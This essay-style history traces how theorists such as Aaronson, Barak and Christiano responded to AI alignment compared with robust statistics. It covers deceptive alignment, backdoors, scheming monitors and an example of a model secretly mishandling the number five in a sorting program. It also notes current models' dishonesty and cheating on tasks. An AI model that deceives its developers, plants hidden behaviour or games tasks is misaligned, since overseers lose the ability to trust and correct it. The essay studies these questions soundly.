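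In *Reform AI Alignment* (November 2022), Aaronson jokingly divided people who worry about AI into two denominations. The "Orthodox" branch, which he associated with Yudkowsky, mainly fears an AI that deceives people and suddenly turns on them, and it sees little value in safety research on existing systems. Aaronson placed himself in the "Reform" branch, which worries at least as much about people who misuse AI and expects a slow disaster that experts see coming for decades. He considered research on existing systems one of the only ways to find out which safety ideas work.

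Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI safety researcher, replied to all eight of Aaronson's contrasts. He accepted the first four as roughly accurate and thought the other four misrepresented the Orthodox view. He wrote that its supporters would love to have mainstream science on their side but doubted that mainstream science could change quickly enough. He agreed that the problem offers little feedback from reality and said this was why he was so pessimistic. He asked how studying the faults of an image generator could show which methods would control an AI that might be deceiving its developers.

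In an interview with Filan (2023), Aaronson explained his standard for choosing problems. He had never thought superhuman AI was impossible, but he held that science needs either a clear mathematical theory or data, because researchers need an external check on whether they are wrong. Quantum computing had a precise theory for decades before it had interesting experiments, while deep learning had plenty of data and almost no theory. In slides for a talk in May 2023, Aaronson wrote that until very recently alignment had neither a clear mathematical theory nor data.

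OpenAI had hoped that he could adapt the famous 1990 theorem IP = PSPACE, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may lie. Suppose a superintelligent alien claims that White can always win at chess. No person could check every possible game, but the theorem shows that the verifier can test the claim by asking a series of random questions, each of which requires only a small calculation. If the claim is false, the alien will almost certainly contradict itself, however clever it is.

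Aaronson couldn't turn the theorem into more than an analogy for supervising an AI smarter than its supervisors, though it looks like an ideal model for the problem. The proof rewrites the rules of chess as an equation and uses the algebra of polynomials to expose a lie, but there is no comparable equation for what it means for an AI to care about people. He worked instead on watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that identify AI-written text. There he could define success exactly and use standard tools from cryptography.

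He was more sympathetic to ARC's attempt to formalise explanations. A mathematician of the 1700s would probably have thought it hopeless to define what a proof is, yet logicians did so in the early twentieth century. But explanation seemed to him harder to define, because a pebble's fall can be explained by the curvature of space-time, by the nearness of the Earth or by the fact that someone let go of it, and the right explanation depends on the question. He thought a successful theory of explanation would be valuable in itself, but was less convinced than Christiano that it would help with alignment.

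Filan objected that the most frightening problems may appear only in systems clever enough to deceive. Aaronson expected deception to develop gradually, like other abilities. He gave the example of a model asked to write a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently. Its code contained a condition named "not five" that was true when the number was five, which would not fool anyone who read it. He agreed that the situation sounded hopeless if AI instead jumped without warning from harmless to secretly plotting. A critic argued that researchers can't safely experiment with superhuman agents more than once, so they need a rigorous theory of them in advance.

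### The explanations offered

Barak, Aaronson and their critics suggest several reasons why theorists accepted one kind of worst-case work more readily than the other. The reasons overlap, and the available evidence can't fully separate them.

In robust statistics, an attacker can corrupt only a fraction ε of the data, while the opponent in some arguments about AI seems to have no limits. Aaronson criticized early alignment research for this and compared it to theology. If one assumes an arbitrarily powerful being, it follows almost at once that nobody can control it. Steinhardt had a similar worry about worst-case assumptions in alignment.

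But theorists don't mind powerful adversaries. The attacker in ε-corruption and the alien in the chess example both have unlimited computing power. Theorems are possible because each is restricted in some other, exact way. The attacker can't replace most of the data, and the alien can't predict the verifier's random questions. Christiano's requirement that a failure story be plausible is a less exact restriction.

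Aaronson thought the most important factor was whether others could check the result. This fits his own move from the question of what makes an AI good to watermarking, where he could prove results. It also fits ARC's work on backdoors, in which the comparison with deceptive alignment was informal but the theorems of Christiano, Hilton and colleagues appeared at a leading theory conference.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is a counterexample, because it attracted many machine learning researchers without containing theorems or new experiments. But it proposed experiments, so readers could see how they might make measurable progress. Kokotajlo's reply to Aaronson raises a different difficulty. If the most dangerous failures are hard to test in advance, a field that works only on testable problems may neglect them.

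Robust statistics was an established discipline, with textbooks, journals and famous open problems long before 2016. A referee could see at once that an efficient substitute for the Tukey median was important, whatever motivated the people who found it. Alignment researchers had to explain their problem, defend its importance and invent the standards for a solution. Christiano partly blamed the theorists' reluctance on their field's growing preference for questions that are easy to formalise.

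The dates support this explanation, but a problem doesn't have to belong to an old discipline to be accepted. Learning from mostly false data was a new problem in 2016, and theorists accepted it quickly because Charikar and colleagues stated it in familiar terms and proved a result about it.

**Harms that people can already see.** Fake reviews, spam and poisoned data were familiar in 2016, while an AI that deceives its developers was a prediction. Kate Crawford had called superintelligence a distraction from existing harms such as bias, and others later made similar complaints. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* criticises public debate for confusing speculative dangers with present ones. Aaronson chose to work on misuse that he expected within a year or so.

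This may explain the attitudes of the public and applied researchers better than those of theorists. Theorists welcomed the early papers on robust statistics, which mentioned practical uses, even though the algorithms often needed far more data than anyone had. Misalignment is also no longer merely hypothetical, since Barak himself lists dishonesty, disobedience and cheating on tasks among the faults of current models.

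Barak and Edelman doubted the threat rather than the method. Both found the takeover scenario unlikely, but Edelman regarded work on worst cases as productive, and Barak has since asked for compliance that survives hostile inputs. Steinhardt, by contrast, takes the danger seriously but doubts that worst-case assumptions are the best way to study it.

These two positions show that researchers can hold either doubt without the other. The surveys suggest that researchers, at least those who replied, do not generally reject the threat. A disagreement about probability can also look like a disagreement about method. Someone who thinks a failure has a 1 percent chance may call the story implausible, while someone who puts it at 20 percent sees an obvious reason to reject the algorithm.

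A doctoral student who attended an Open Philanthropy workshop worried that safety methods developed early would become useless if AI technology changed. In the 1890s, New York had more than a hundred thousand working horses, and a sensible planner would have looked for better ways to remove their manure. Cars then made the problem irrelevant and brought new dangers the planner could not have foreseen. The student's worry fits the 2016 survey, in which most respondents thought Russell's problem mattered but preferred other work for the time being.

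A theorem about corrupted data stays true whatever engineers build, so it doesn't depend on forecasts in this way. Christiano's method is meant to have the same advantage. The objection has also weakened over time, because developers of the most capable models still use gradient-based training and reinforcement learning, two of the methods that the student thought might disappear.

One explanation for the difference in reception is that the AI safety researchers wrote forum posts instead of papers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu published their report on the diamond in the vault as an online document, and most discussion of Christiano's method took place in blog comments. A reader of Aaronson's post dismissed the field as a heap of essays and asked its members to show what they had built. Academics have little reason to study work that isn't cited in their journals.

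But informal writing has sometimes worked very well. Steinhardt's blog series received the highest ratings in Gates and Burns's study. OpenAI recruited Aaronson because some of its staff read his blog, and Barak and Edelman published their own objections on a blog and a forum. Style and the author's background may matter more to readers than where the work is published. ARC's backdoor research doesn't settle the question, because it gained theorems at the same time as it became a formal paper.

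**Predictions of extinction.** Aaronson reported that many people saw alignment as a modern religion with prophets and an end-times prophecy. The student with the horse example thought the label "AI safety" could unfairly give good technical work a bad reputation, and preferred to say that a method makes AI more robust. Amodei and colleagues had likewise left extreme scenarios out of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

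This was probably a larger obstacle in 2016 than it is now. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning. Many of their colleagues strongly disagreed, but after that researchers could raise the subject without seeming fringe.

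### Changes by late 2026

Governments have begun to pay theorists to work on alignment. In 2023, the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy offered $20 million for research on safe learning systems. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with an initial £15 million from the institute and its partners. The project's research areas include computational complexity, learning theory, game theory and cryptography. Shafi Goldwasser, who helped prove that undetectable backdoors are possible, joined its expert advisers.

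This money gives theorists a reason to look at alignment whatever they think of the danger, much as Liang's grants did for robust machine learning. It is therefore better evidence of what funders want than of what theorists believe. In the list of research areas, the funders also ask theorists to find precise problems within alignment, which Aaronson was unable to do.

Universities now teach the subject as well. Barak runs a course on AI alignment and safety at Harvard. His guest lecturers in autumn 2026 included John Schulman, who spoke about reward hacking, and Nicholas Carlini, who spoke about AI's abilities in cyber-attacks. Both had helped write the problem lists for machine learning researchers. Kokotajlo, who had defended the Orthodox position against Aaronson, spoke about how AI might improve itself.

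Work on actual models has narrowed the disagreement among theorists. In 2022, Barak and Edelman questioned whether dangerous long-term goals would arise at all. By 2026, Barak was asking developers to look for scheming throughout training, because a model already good at scheming might be very hard to detect. He still expects such monitoring to give enough warning, whereas Christiano is looking for guarantees that would hold without monitoring.
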